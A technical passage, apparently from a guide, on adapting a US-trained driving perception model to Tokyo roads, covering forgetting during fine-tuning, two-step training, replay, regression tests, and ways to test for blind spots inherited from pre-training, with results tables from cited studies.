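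Suppose the backbone computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 for a parked car and x₂ is 1 for fallen cargo. The output layer multiplies this feature by v to get an obstacle score, which should be 1 for either object. After pre-training, b₁ and b₂ both equal 1. Fine-tuning starts with a new output layer, where v is 0, and uses local images that contain only parked cars, so b₂ stays at 1. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps b₁² − v² at 1 and stops when v × b₁ = 1, which gives b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. Parked cars now score 1, but fallen cargo scores only 0.79. A system that reports only obstacles scoring at least 0.8 would miss it.

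Training v alone first avoids this loss. With the backbone frozen, v rises to 1 and both objects get the correct score, so no error remains to change the backbone when the engineers unfreeze it. Kumar and colleagues recommend these two steps, training the output layer first and then the whole model. Real features are never this good, so the backbone still changes in the second step, but usually much less than it would without the first.

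They compared the methods on image classifiers, using test images similar to the fine-tuning data and ten sets of less similar images. For one of these sets, they trained the model on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Familiar images, average | Unfamiliar images, average | North America | Africa and Europe |
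|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 56.5 | 32.0 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 36.6 |
| Two-step training | 85.7 | 68.9 | 51.8 | 36.8 |

Two-step training had the best averages, but on satellite images from the region used for training, it scored 4.7 points lower than full fine-tuning. A company that will sell only in Japan might not accept that loss. Full fine-tuning also did better than training the output layer alone on two test sets that closely resembled the fine-tuning data. Stopping full fine-tuning early did not fix its lower accuracy on unfamiliar images. Even when the researchers used those test images to choose the stopping point, it averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone.

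Their feature measurements support the explanation, but they show more clearly that full fine-tuning moves features much further than two-step training does than that it moves them unevenly. On a set of animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, only 11% less. Two-step training moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009.

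### Object detectors

A detector has several modules after its backbone, which propose boxes, classify them and adjust their edges. In *Mind the Backbone*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2023) therefore trained all of these modules first, with the backbone frozen, and then trained the whole detector. In one experiment they trained on 2,965 images from Cityscapes, recorded mostly in German cities, and tested on BDD, a collection of American driving footage. The scores are average precision, out of 100, for outlining each object.

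| Method | ResNet50, Cityscapes | ResNet50, BDD | ConvNeXt, Cityscapes | ConvNeXt, BDD | EfficientNet, Cityscapes | EfficientNet, BDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 28.3 | 7.7 | 31.1 | 7.8 | 25.2 | 6.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 33.5 | 5.1 | 35.8 | 9.7 | 31.5 | 5.1 |
| Two-step training | 34.7 | 5.5 | 37.1 | 11.5 | 32.9 | 7.3 |
| Two-step with weight penalty | 34.5 | 9.6 | 37.2 | 11.7 | 32.5 | 7.6 |

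With ResNet50, full fine-tuning added 5 points on Cityscapes but lowered the BDD score by a third, and two-step training recovered little of that loss. ConvNeXt improved on both datasets. The remedy for classifiers therefore works only partly for detectors, and the choice of backbone matters a lot.

The penalty in the last row discourages weights from moving far from their pre-trained values. It adds a term to the detection loss:

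L = L_detection + λ Σ rᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and rᵢ is the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights, measured after the frozen stage. In networks fine-tuned on everyday photographs, the network-wide average of this ratio was 1.34 for ResNet50, 0.13 for ConvNeXt and 0.06 for EfficientNet. Across 14 networks, Saito and colleagues found that a higher ratio went with a smaller gain, or a loss, on unfamiliar images. But EfficientNet, which had the lowest of these three ratios, still lost accuracy on BDD under full fine-tuning, so the example company should measure forgetting in its own candidates rather than infer it from the architecture.

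All of the BDD scores are low, so none of these detectors would be usable on American roads. But the penalty helped fairly consistently, and it lowered Cityscapes scores by at most half a point compared with two-step training alone. It also helped with rare objects in LVIS, a photograph collection with many rare classes. Two-step training lowered precision on those classes compared with a frozen backbone, while adding the penalty raised it slightly, from 10.2 to 10.7.

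### Kerbs and rocks that a driving model stopped reporting

*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in vision-language models after fine-tuning for driving. In one case, the planner ReCogDrive overlooked kerbs and rocks that its base model, InternVL3-8B, had recognised in the same scene, and it planned an unsafe path. Huang and colleagues also tried ReCogDrive on their van.

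To find out how common this was, they combined 14 driving datasets that already had written descriptions with WOD-E2E, a set of unusual driving scenes that they had a language model describe. A second language model listed the elements in each image, such as a police officer or a goose. They then gave every element e a rarity score:

r(e) = log((N + α)/(nₑ + α))

N is the number of images, nₑ is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that stops a very rare element from dominating. With α = 1, kerbs visible in 15,000 of the 20,000 Tokyo images would score 0.29, and fallen cargo visible in four would score 8.3. An image's score is the sum over its elements, adjusted so that a long list of common objects does not inflate it. People selected 1,000 of the roughly 2,500 highest-scoring images for the test and corrected their labels. The remaining data became a training set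 of 180,000 scenes from 15 sources, with 900,000 questions and answers.

The test asks a model to name the noteworthy objects in an image. A language model acting as judge gives each labelled object a score sᵢ of 1 if the answer clearly covers it, 0.5 if it does so vaguely and 0 if it does not. *Object recall* is the average over all N objects, and *knowledge retention* compares recall before and after fine-tuning:

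recall = (1/N) Σ sᵢ

retention = recall after / recall before

The table covers the nine driving models whose base models the researchers also tested. Its last column gives scores on a separate set of questions about traffic and driving decisions.

| Driving model | Object recall, base model | Object recall, fine-tuned | Retention | Traffic questions, base → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-8B | 55.2 | 41.3 | 75% | 42.4 → 45.5 |
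| ReCogDrive-2B | 50.8 | 36.1 | 71% | 31.5 → 42.2 |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 47.7 | 32.2 | 68% | 31.0 → 46.3 |
| ImpromptuVLA-3B | 36.8 | 25.2 | 68% | 28.7 → 33.0 |
| Mini-InternVL, BDD-X data | 37.1 | 19.8 | 53% | 30.0 → 33.8 |
| SafeAuto, DriveLM data | 19.1 | 8.3 | 43% | 25.2 → 10.2 |
| Mini-InternVL, DriveLM data | 37.1 | 13.3 | 36% | 30.0 → 33.1 |
| SafeAuto, BDD-X data | 19.1 | 6.1 | 32% | 25.2 → 20.1 |
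| WiseAD | 19.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 19.5 → 19.8 |

The retention figures here follow the formula. The paper reports 41.8% for SafeAuto with DriveLM data and 30% for WiseAD, but these do not match its own recall scores.

Object recall fell in all nine models, yet seven scored at least slightly higher than their base models on traffic questions. An assessor who looked only at the traffic questions would have concluded that fine-tuning had improved most of the models.

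Mao and colleagues conclude that varied training data reduces forgetting, because the models trained on many sources retained the most. But those models also differed from the others in base model and training method. InternVL2-4B, the base of both Mini-InternVL models, allows a closer comparison, with mixed results. It retained 36% after fine-tuning on DriveLM alone, 53% on BDD-X alone, and 43% on the researchers' own 15-source dataset, though the training methods may have differed here too.

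They also compared methods on one base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. *Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) keep each old weight matrix W fixed and add a small correction PQ to it, where P and Q are thin matrices. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 16,384 trainable weights instead of 1,048,576.

| Method | Object recall | Retention | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
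| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 64% | 35.4 |
| Low-rank adapter | 23.8 | 65% | 22.3 |
| Several adapters, chosen by scene | 27.4 | 74% | 35.0 |
| Several adapters and learned prompts | 29.0 | 79% | 41.0 |

Recall differed by only 0.2 points between low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning, which is negligible, although the paper describes the adapters as retaining more. Changing few weights evidently does not guarantee a small change in the model's output. The last row shows the paper's own method, Drive Expert Adapter, which keeps the base model frozen, adds learned prompts that match the type of question, and uses a small network to choose among adapters for different driving scenes. It did best on both measures but still lost a fifth of the original recall.

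Using language models as judges makes these figures somewhat less reliable. Qwen3VL-235B drafted the labels for the test images, and a related model, Qwen3-Max, judged the answers behind the published scores. Both could be biased toward mentioning the same kinds of objects. However, people corrected the labels, and the ranking of the driving models hardly changed when the researchers switched to judges from Google and OpenAI. (The paper lists different versions of those judges in two places.) Agreement among judges makes the ranking more credible but doesn't establish that a retention rate of 68% is accurate. A comparison with human judges on a few hundred answers would help.

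A more serious difficulty is that the test measures only what a model mentions. Fine-tuning on short driving answers could teach a model to leave out a rock that its features still represent. The omission is dangerous for a planner that relies on those answers, whether the model has lost the information or only stopped mentioning it, but the remedies differ. To tell the two apart, engineers could ask the model directly whether there is a rock on the road, or train a simple classifier on its features to detect rocks. If either succeeds, the backbone has kept the information and the later layers need correcting. The example model outputs boxes and lines, so its missed detections would be easier to count.

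### Comparing the methods

Freezing the backbone can help a lot when the local labels contain little information about perception. In an early simulator experiment, Li, Motoyoshi and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Self-Driving*, trained a perception module to classify pixels and estimate distances, then trained a driving module on steering and braking. With the perception module frozen, the car completed 62% of the hardest routes in a new town and new weather. When the driving data could also change the perception module, it completed 33%. Training on steering labels did not directly penalize the perception module for getting pixel classes or distances wrong.

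Freezing the backbone does not protect the layers after it. *FrozenDrive* (2026), a study of models that generate driving images from text, reports that training extra layers on top of a frozen backbone also made the images follow the text less closely. The example company can avoid such losses on US roads by keeping the old output layers and adding separate ones for Japan. It must also freeze the running averages in any batch-normalisation layers, which can otherwise keep changing even when the weights are frozen.

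*Replay* mixes some of the earlier training data into fine-tuning. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) took a ResNet-18 with 69% accuracy on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its ImageNet accuracy fell to 39% without replay and 63% with it. Replay preserved most of the model's accuracy on the replayed data, but not the extra robustness that pre-training had given it on a new set of CIFAR-style pictures.

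Replaying a little old data during fine-tuning may be enough. *Frozen in Time* (2026) adapted a physics model from simulated to measured fluid flow, and recovered most of the lost performance on simulations by including 1% old simulation data in the training mixture. It is unknown whether 1% would be enough for driving images. *RECALL* (2026) found a large benefit from replay in robot control, where models succeeded on 95.6% of previously mastered tasks with full replay and 56.4% with new data alone. However, the model trained on new data alone also succeeded on only 0.4% of the tasks in that data, so forgetting was not its only problem.

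Replay can also reduce the gains from fine-tuning. *Seeing Clearly, Forgetting Deeply* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines models that generate driving videos. Vista, a version fine-tuned for driving, produced more realistic-looking videos than its base model, but its simulated car stopped correctly at red lights in 12% of clips, compared with 30% before fine-tuning. Vista was also worse at keeping road users visible for as long as they should be. The researchers fine-tuned the base model themselves while replaying videos of everyday human activities. Their version recovered about two-thirds of Vista's loss in visibility, but achieved only a tenth of its gain on one measure of video quality. Vista had trained on about 1,700 hours of driving, so replay may not explain the whole difference.

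Engineers can also average the old and new weights after training, a method that Saito and colleagues credit to Wortsman and colleagues:

w = (1 − a)w_old + a·w_new

They choose the value of a between 0 and 1 by testing several mixtures. Testing them needs no further training, but the two models must have the same architecture and compatible output classes.

| Method | What it protects | What it costs | How failure shows |
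|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | All of the old features | The model can't learn a visual distinction the backbone lacks | Errors on a slice stay high even on its training images |
| Full fine-tuning | Nothing by design | The most training memory and a high risk of forgetting | The Tokyo average rises while rare or missing cases get worse |
| Low-rank adapters | The original weights, which engineers can restore by removing the adapter | Less capacity to learn, and little protection while the adapter is active | Rare objects disappear from the output, or local scores barely improve |
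| Two-step training | Features, from large changes early in training | An extra training stage and sometimes a lower local score | Unfamiliar slices get worse between the first step and the second |
| Averaging old and new weights | Some of what each model can do | Part of the local improvement | Old errors return, or the mixture does worse than both models |
| Replay of source data | Cases in the replayed sample | Storage, training time and possible label conflicts | The source average holds up while cases outside the sample get worse |

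### Freezing the backbone also preserves its faults

The company wants the model to keep detecting debris and to stop treating solid yellow lines as the edge of the roadway. Freezing the backbone helps preserve debris detection but may make the yellow-line fault impossible to correct. In experiments by Salman and colleagues, a planted fault survived when the backbone was frozen, even when the new training images contradicted it, but full fine-tuning on the same images removed it.

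The milder methods also bring back some of the fault. If fine-tuning lowers a linear classifier's weight on yellow from 3 to 0, averaging the old and new models equally raises it to 1.5. A penalty on changing the weights likewise keeps it closer to 3. Replaying US highway images restores the American meaning of yellow lines unless engineers exclude the lines' function from the error calculation.

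Two-step training helps engineers decide whether the backbone has to change. After the first step, they can test the model on the yellow lines in its own training set. If it still gets the lines' function wrong after enough training, the frozen features are probably inadequate and the backbone needs to change. If it gets them right in training but wrong on new streets, it is better to add more varied yellow lines to the training set. If it gets them right in both, the company has little reason to risk the second step to fix this fault.

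If the backbone needs to change, a reasonable starting point is a low learning rate, a weak weight penalty and a small replay set chosen for debris and other cases missing from the Tokyo data. The engineers should then compare runs on the fault and on the old abilities separately. Suppose the frozen model classifies 55% of yellow lines correctly and finds 88% of debris, while the fully fine-tuned model scores 92% and 61%. The fully fine-tuned model's average is 5 points higher, but a vehicle that misses 39% of debris is hardly acceptable. The company should set a minimum score for each task before training.

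### The regression test after every round

A *regression test* checks whether a new version of a model fails on cases that an earlier version handled. It needs a fixed set of correctly labelled images from places that appear in no training or replay set, and the pre-trained model's stored outputs on those images. Engineers should run the test after every round of fine-tuning, including rounds meant to change only one class.

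The comparison has to be case by case, because an average lets new successes hide new failures. Suppose the pre-trained model traces 860 of 1,000 wet lines at night and the fine-tuned model traces 870. The average has improved by one point. But if the new model misses 60 of the original 860 and finds 70 others, it has forgotten 7% of what the old one could do:

forgetting rate = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / cases the old model got right

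The retention measure in Mao and colleagues' benchmark has this weakness too, since it divides one average by another. Some cases will change between any two training runs, so the engineers should repeat a run with a different random seed to measure the normal variation.

Each new version needs to be compared with both the last release and the original pre-trained model. If every round of fine-tuning loses 2% of the lines the previous version traced and recovers none, each loss looks small, but after five rounds the model has lost almost 10% of the lines the original traced.

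The test set should cover the zero-shot slices and the rare objects that the pre-trained model could recognise. The engineers can score how rare each element is in the Tokyo training labels, as Mao and colleagues did, to find objects that fine-tuning rarely or never reinforces. Tokyo footage may contain too little debris to test on, so the company should keep a US test set for debris even if the model will drive only in Japan. The same test run should include TRIAGE's checks on altered images.

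Some forgetting is intended when a marking has a different meaning in the new country. A model for Japan alone, for example, should stop applying the American label "left edge of the roadway" to solid yellow lines. Engineers should leave such labels out of the forgetting rate but still score the line's position and colour.

If one model will serve both countries, it has to pass the full American test again, with American labels and the country input set to the United States. In Andreassen and colleagues' experiment, the model was scoring 92% on its new task when its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39%, so good results in Tokyo are not evidence that the model still works in the US. The engineers should also run each country's images with the wrong country setting. If the reported function of a yellow line does not change, the model is not using the country input and may be inferring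 the country from the scenery, which could fail on a Japanese expressway that looks like an American highway. A new version that fails in either country should not replace the old one there, and the company may do better to maintain two models.

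## Testing a fine-tuned model for inherited blind spots

A regression test compares a new model with an older one, so it cannot reveal a fault that both share. If the example model treated solid yellow lines as the edge of the roadway before fine-tuning and still does, it will pass. To find such a fault, a safety assessor has to predict which faults the model is likely to have inherited from pre-training and test for them directly.

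### From the training record to a list of predictions

The assessor first obtains a record of all the data used to train the model. For each dataset, the record should include the country, the types of road, the dates, the amount of footage and the instructions given to labellers. If another model produced some of the labels, the record should name it, since its mistakes may have become training targets. The record should also cover the earliest pre-training. The example company pre-trained its model on US highways, but the backbone may have started as a network trained on ImageNet, with faults of its own.

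The company should also supply the weights of every version, each with a checksum, which is a short code computed from the file. The assessor can then confirm that the "before" and "after" results come from the right models.

If another organisation pre-trained the backbone on web images, a complete record of the training data may not exist. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) consider it impractical to trace the data used to train large pre-trained models, so their driving benchmark allows any outside pre-training. Without a complete record, the assessor has to rely more on tests of the pre-trained model itself.

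Next, the assessor lists the conditions in the ODD that were rare or labelled differently in the source data. For each one, the assessor writes down the error the model is likely to make, before seeing any results, and chooses a comparison case that should not cause that error.

| Condition in Tokyo | In the US data | Predicted error | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid yellow line between lanes in the same direction | Solid yellow lines nearly always mark the left edge | "Left edge of the roadway" | White line in the same position |
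| Broken white centre line | Broken white lines divide lanes in the same direction | Oncoming lane reported as a same-direction lane | Broken white line between same-direction lanes |
| Red triangular stop sign | Only yield signs have this shape | "Yield" | Octagonal stop sign in US images |
| Moped waiting side-on at a corner | Almost no examples | No detection | Moped seen from behind |

Predicting the specific wrong answer makes the test more informative. If the model mislabels yellow lines in many different ways, it may have learned them poorly. If it nearly always labels them "left edge", a much better explanation is that it is still applying the American interpretation.

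The list may be longer than the budget allows. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, suggests giving each slice a weight:

w ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Severity is the harm a missed hazard could cause, and exposure is how plausible the condition is in the operational design domain (ODD). Detectability is how easily the model should cope with the condition, and overreliance is the risk that good average performance makes people trust the model too much. An image's priority is the sum of the weights of the slices it belongs to.

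Hüger tried this on 1,000 driving frames with a small pedestrian detector. The share of frames that belonged to a risk slice and contained a missed pedestrian was 34.0% among 200 randomly chosen frames and 98.5% among the 200 with the highest priority. But 634 of the 1,000 frames belonged to no slice, so random selection could reach only about 37% on average. The detector was also weak, missing 95.5% of pedestrians in the random frames and 87.3% in the prioritised ones. The method selected frames from the chosen slices, but the result does not show that those slices were harder.

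Hüger's advice on reporting is more useful. Only two of the 1,000 frames showed night scenes, and no selection method could add more. The assessor should therefore publish the number of cases in each slice next to its score and identify the slices with too little evidence.

Finally, the assessor tests the predictions on local cases that the company did not use to fine-tune the model or to choose between models. Ideally, the assessor collects some of these cases independently. Once the company has used a failure to improve the model, the assessor needs to retest it on new streets.

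### Running three models on the same cases

The central comparison uses the base model (the pre-trained model before fine-tuning), the fine-tuned model and a control model fine-tuned on the same Tokyo data. Suppose the assessor runs the base and fine-tuned models on 1,000 Tokyo cases, with these results:

| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 900 | The model kept the ability |
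| Wrong | Right | 60 | Fine-tuning repaired the error |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Forgetting, or variation between runs |
| Wrong | Wrong | 25 | Inheritance, thin local data or a hard case |

The rise in accuracy from 91.5% to 96.0% doesn't explain why 25 cases failed both times. If the control model gets 18 of the 25 right, the images and the Tokyo training data were evidently good enough for some model to learn those cases, so the 18 may be inherited blind spots. The other 7 may be hard, perhaps because the paint is worn or a truck hides most of the line. They could also be cases that both kinds of pre-training omitted. People should look at all 7, since some could have the wrong label.

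When cases are chosen because one model failed on them, almost any other model will get some of them right, even if its pre-training was no better. The company should therefore fine-tune a second copy of the original model with a different random seed. If the second copy gets only 3 of the 25 cases right, the control's score of 18 is good evidence that the starting models differ. If it gets 16 right, most of the errors vary from run to run, and the control's score is only weak evidence about inheritance.

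Fine-tuning results can vary widely with the random seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of biases in language models, repeated fine-tuning with three seeds. One model's score for negativity bias was −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 in the three runs. With only one control run, the conclusion about that bias could have depended on the seed.

The assessor should also check whether the base and fine-tuned models give the same wrong answer. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compares text models this way. The more deeply rooted a bias was, by the paper's measure, the more often the fine-tuned model preferred the same answer as the pre-trained one. Where the answers differed, repeated patterns in the fine-tuning data could explain the new one. If the example model changes its answer for a yellow line from "left edge" to "oncoming lane", the assessor should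 examine the Tokyo labels more closely. But a matching answer doesn't rule out the local data as a cause, because the paper also reports training examples that reinforced what the pre-trained model already preferred.

### Comparing models with different labels

The US model has no class for a yellow line that forbids lane changes, so fine-tuning may appear to have fixed a visual fault when it has only added the missing class.

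It is better to compare all three models using groups that apply to all of them, such as roadway edges, boundaries with oncoming traffic and boundaries between lanes in the same direction. The assessor assigns each model's classes to these groups and adds up the probabilities within each group. Suppose a line separates lanes in the same direction, and the base model gives 40% to "left edge", 32% to "broken lane line" and 28% to "solid lane line". The most likely class is "left edge", but the two lane-line classes total 60%, so the model identifies the correct group.

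For labels with no equivalent, the assessor can report the cases separately, or train the same small classifier on each model's frozen features, using the same Tokyo labels, to check whether the features contain the distinction each label makes.

An object detector reports a box only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more mopeds but also produces more false alarms. The assessor should therefore also set the thresholds so that all three models produce the same number of false alarms per image. Otherwise, the control may seem to handle mopeds better merely because it reports more boxes.

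### Why the control is not proof

A control usually differs from the original model in other ways besides the suspected cause. If the company chooses one pre-trained on European city streets, its training data will contain fewer yellow edge lines, but also more junctions, bicycles and narrow lanes. Any of these differences could explain why it performs better on Tokyo's lines. A control trained from random weights, like the one Salman and colleagues used for the chain-link fence, removes every effect of pre-training, so the comparison cannot show which part of the pre-training data was responsible. Such a control may also be too inaccurate overall for a useful comparison.

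The strongest test is to repeat the pre-training and change only the suspected content. The company could recolour half of the yellow edge lines in its US footage white, update their colour labels, pre-train a second model on the result, and fine-tune both models on the same Tokyo data with several seeds. If the fault is consistently smaller in the second model, the American lines very likely caused it. Repeating pre-training is expensive, so a company may only be able to run this test on a smaller network, and the result might not carry over to the full-sized one.

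### Editing one feature of an image

A paired edit changes only one feature of an image, so a consistent change in the model's output must come from the edit. To test the yellow line, the assessor can recolour only the line white. It still separates the same two lanes, so if the model labels the yellow version "edge" and the white one "lane line", it is relying on colour. The rule on changing lanes does depend on the line's colour, so the assessor should not score the label for that rule on these pairs.

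Editing can affect the output even when the feature doesn't matter, for instance by blurring the paint. To allow for this, the assessor can also make a dummy edit that repaints the line in its original yellow with the same tool. If d is the share of images on which the answer changes, the effect of colour is roughly

effect = d(recoloured white) − d(repainted yellow)

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used the same precaution with text in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They altered the written reasoning that driving models produce before choosing a path, then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning.

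Running the pairs through all three models tests whether the fine-tuned model inherited its sensitivity to the edit from the base model. If recolouring changes the answer on 60% of images for the base model, 20% for the fine-tuned model and 2% for the control, fine-tuning has reduced the dependence on colour without removing it.

*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automated paired edits using local traffic rules. Language models converted 38 German and 72 Californian rules into tests such as "if a red light appears at this intersection, the vehicle should slow down". Other software chose a suitable recording, added the object named in the test to an image and generated a short video from it. The researchers checked whether six driving models changed speed or steering as the rule required. Violation rates ranged from 9.1% to 27.8%, depending on the model and the country.

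Only 40.7% of the edited German cases and 47.9% of the Californian ones passed automatic checks that the road type was unchanged, the test was logical and the edit was visible. Fifteen licensed drivers judged a sample of 118 valid cases, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones 66.2% of the time. The drivers considered about a third of the violations reported by the software to be acceptable driving. The method is too unreliable for a safety decision, but it could help an assessor find cases to examine.

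People should therefore inspect every edited image. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two annotators checked that each edit was complete, that the road, other road users and viewpoint had not changed, and that the image looked realistic. Even a simple colour change can alter nearby pixels. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "edits leakage" in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, and they reduced it by confining the edit to a mask of the object.

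Removing an object from an image is easier than adding one. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a test of editing roadside traffic images, GPT Image 2 successfully removed vehicles in 90.0% of cases and inserted them in 76.7%. An inserted vehicle needs the right size, direction, lighting and contact with the road. To test how mopeds affect the example model, the assessor should preferably erase the mopeds from copies of real Tokyo images.

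A simulator can change a whole scene in the same controlled way. Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, each with the same location and traffic but one difference, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned driving models fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the unchanged routes. SimLingo's success rate was 79.3% on the unchanged routes and 55.0% on the changed ones. These results measure driving, so the assessor would still have to inspect the perception output to find out whether a model had failed to detect the animal.

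### Automatic searches for weak slices

A list of predictions covers only the differences somebody thought of. *Slice discovery* searches a model's errors for other conditions they share.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose conditions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Some proposals come from general knowledge and others from descriptions of the test images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises, which guards against conditions that the vision-language model has matched to the wrong objects.

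To measure how often the search finds real error slices, researchers collected the errors of several models on about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, driving and faces. Three researchers defined 21 error slices for object detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours labeling these and a similar set for segmentation.

| Method | Slices proposed | Proposed slices related to a real one | Real slices found |
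|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 74% | 90% |
| HiBug2, which combines tags | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |

A search of a real Tokyo test set would probably do worse. Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer, so no unrelated errors could mislead the search. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that had helped propose the slices, to decide whether a proposed slice was related to a real one.

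Prior knowledge mattered more than patterns in the images. The precision of the ten best matches for each slice was 0.62 for proposals from prior knowledge, 0.21 for proposals from the images, and 0.73 for both together. An assessor should therefore add the known differences between American and Japanese roads to the search.

The search cannot find a weakness in conditions that the test images rarely show. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had too few examples of cars hidden by trees to tell whether they formed a weak slice. With thousands of tag combinations, some slices will also look weak by chance. The assessor should test any slice the search finds on new images, and the number of images needed depends on confidence limits.

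In *VISLIX* (2025), experts used the paper's software to prepare a validation report on a car detector and identified 13 slices. One expert suspected that snow was causing errors and adjusted a search for "car in the snow weather" until the slice included 5 false detections and 8 missed cars. The slice had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. Because the expert chose the slice's boundary while looking at the errors, these figures are a reason to collect more snow images, but they cannot establish how well the detector works in snow.

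A slice may also be weak for reasons other than inheritance. To look for inheritance, the assessor can run the search on the cases that the base and fine-tuned models both get wrong and the control gets right. Eighteen cases are too few to search, so this requires a much larger test set.

### Image perturbations

Perturbation tests alter a whole image, for example with noise, blur, fog or a change in brightness. The original labels usually remain valid, so engineers can make thousands of test images without relabelling them. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) catalogued 38 types of perturbation and tested 32 of them at five strengths. The tests used two systems, one that classified every pixel in a road image and one that steered and controlled speed in a simulator, and all 32 types exposed failures.

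The 32 may not all be equally serious. The researchers set the maximum strength just below the point at which they could no longer understand the scene, so failures near that level are not surprising. The assessor can learn more by comparing the strengths at which the base, fine-tuned and control models begin to fail. If the base and fine-tuned models lose lane lines in light fog and the control does not, the weakness may be inherited.

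Perturbation tests can easily miss errors that arise when a marking means something different in the new country. Engineers sometimes score these tests by comparing the model's output on the altured image with its output on the original. If the example model calls a yellow line the left edge in clear weather, rain and fog, it passes because its output is stable, although every answer is wrong. The assessor also has to compare each answer with the correct label.

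Even so, one of the 32 perturbations, conversion to greyscale, helps diagnose the yellow-line fault. It turns pure yellow into a grey about 89% as bright as white. If the model still outputs "left edge", colour cannot be the only reason, and the line's solid pattern or position may be responsible. If the output changes to "lane line", the model was probably relying on colour. The assessor should not count the loss of the no-lane-change label as a failure, because greyscale removes the information the model needs.

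### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Some systems have a monitor that estimates whether an image is unlike the training data, so that the vehicle can slow down or hand control to the driver. A simple monitor uses the model's confidence and raises an alarm if the highest class probability is below a threshold. Another measures the distance from the image's features to the nearest training example:

D(x) = minᵢ ‖g(x) − g(xᵢ)‖

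Here g is the backbone and the xᵢ are the training images. A large D suggests that the training images include nothing similar to the input, so D could help flag a streetcar or an unusual construction vehicle.

Both kinds of monitor can miss a confident inherited error. Suppose the model's last layer gives a solid yellow line in Tokyo a score of 6 for "left edge", 2 for "lane line" and 1 for "centre line". Softmax, the standard way to convert scores into probabilities, gives "left edge" e⁶/(e⁶ + e² + e¹) ≈ 98%, so the confidence monitor raises no alarm. The distance monitor may not raise one either. The US training data contains many solid yellow lines with similar features, but the meaning the model learned for them is wrong in Tokyo.

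Distances can also be large for irrelevant reasons. When Wu and colleagues searched for Polish training data, whole-image distance favoured unusual pictures that had nothing to do with signs. A safety monitor based on it could have the same weakness. Public benchmarks are of limited help in finding inherited faults. Zhang and colleagues point out that Fishyscapes, a benchmark for unexpected objects in street scenes, tests for anomalies but does not identify systematic failures.

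The assessor can measure the monitor's value on the 1,000 Tokyo cases. Suppose that, at its chosen threshold, the monitor raises false alarms on 48 (5%) of the 960 cases that the fine-tuned model gets right. If it flags only 1 of the 18 candidates for inheritance, its detection rate is about 6%, barely above its false alarm rate.

Running the control model alongside the fine-tuned one would catch more errors. Their outputs differ on all 18 candidates, because the control is right and the fine-tuned model is wrong. They would also differ whenever only the control is wrong, so 35 such cases would produce 35 false alarms. The system would also need enough computing power for two models. This may be impractical in a car, but it is an easy way to find suspicious images in recorded footage.

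### A benchmark that withholds the country's name

The traffic-rule benchmark that Ma and colleagues released in June 2026 has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes from China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of the wrong options would be correct in another country. To check that each question depended on local rules, the researchers kept the scene fixed and substituted other countries' rules. This and basic quality checks reduced about 17,000 questions to 5,800. Experts reviewed a random 10%, and a language model that agreed with them 91% of the time checked all the candidates. Score differences of a few points could therefore come from labelling errors.

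Given only the scene and the question, seven models scored between 2.0% and 46.9% on the perception questions for Japan. The lowest score, from LLaVA-1.6-7B, is far below what a model that couldn't see the sign would get by guessing, with any normal number of options. A model could score that low by consistently choosing answers that are correct in other countries. However, these questions are mostly about road signs, so repeated mistakes on a few designs, such as the triangular stop sign, might account for much of the low score.

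Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models so that they would apply local rules without having them in the prompt. During training, a copy of the model that could read the relevant rule taught another copy that could not. InternVL3-8B's overall score rose from 61.0% to 77.3%, but its perception scores did not improve everywhere:

| Country | Perception score before | After |
|---|---|---|
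| Japan | 17.6% | 94.1% |
| United Kingdom | 84.2% | 90.5% |
| United States | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| Singapore | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| India | 87.3% | 81.5% |
| China | 75.3% | 66.8% |

The gain for Japan shows that fine-tuning can correct a very large error of this kind. The researchers drew the training data from the benchmark's six countries, so an assessor would want to confirm that no training scenes appear in the test. The losses in four countries are a reason to rerun all the old tests after adding local rules.

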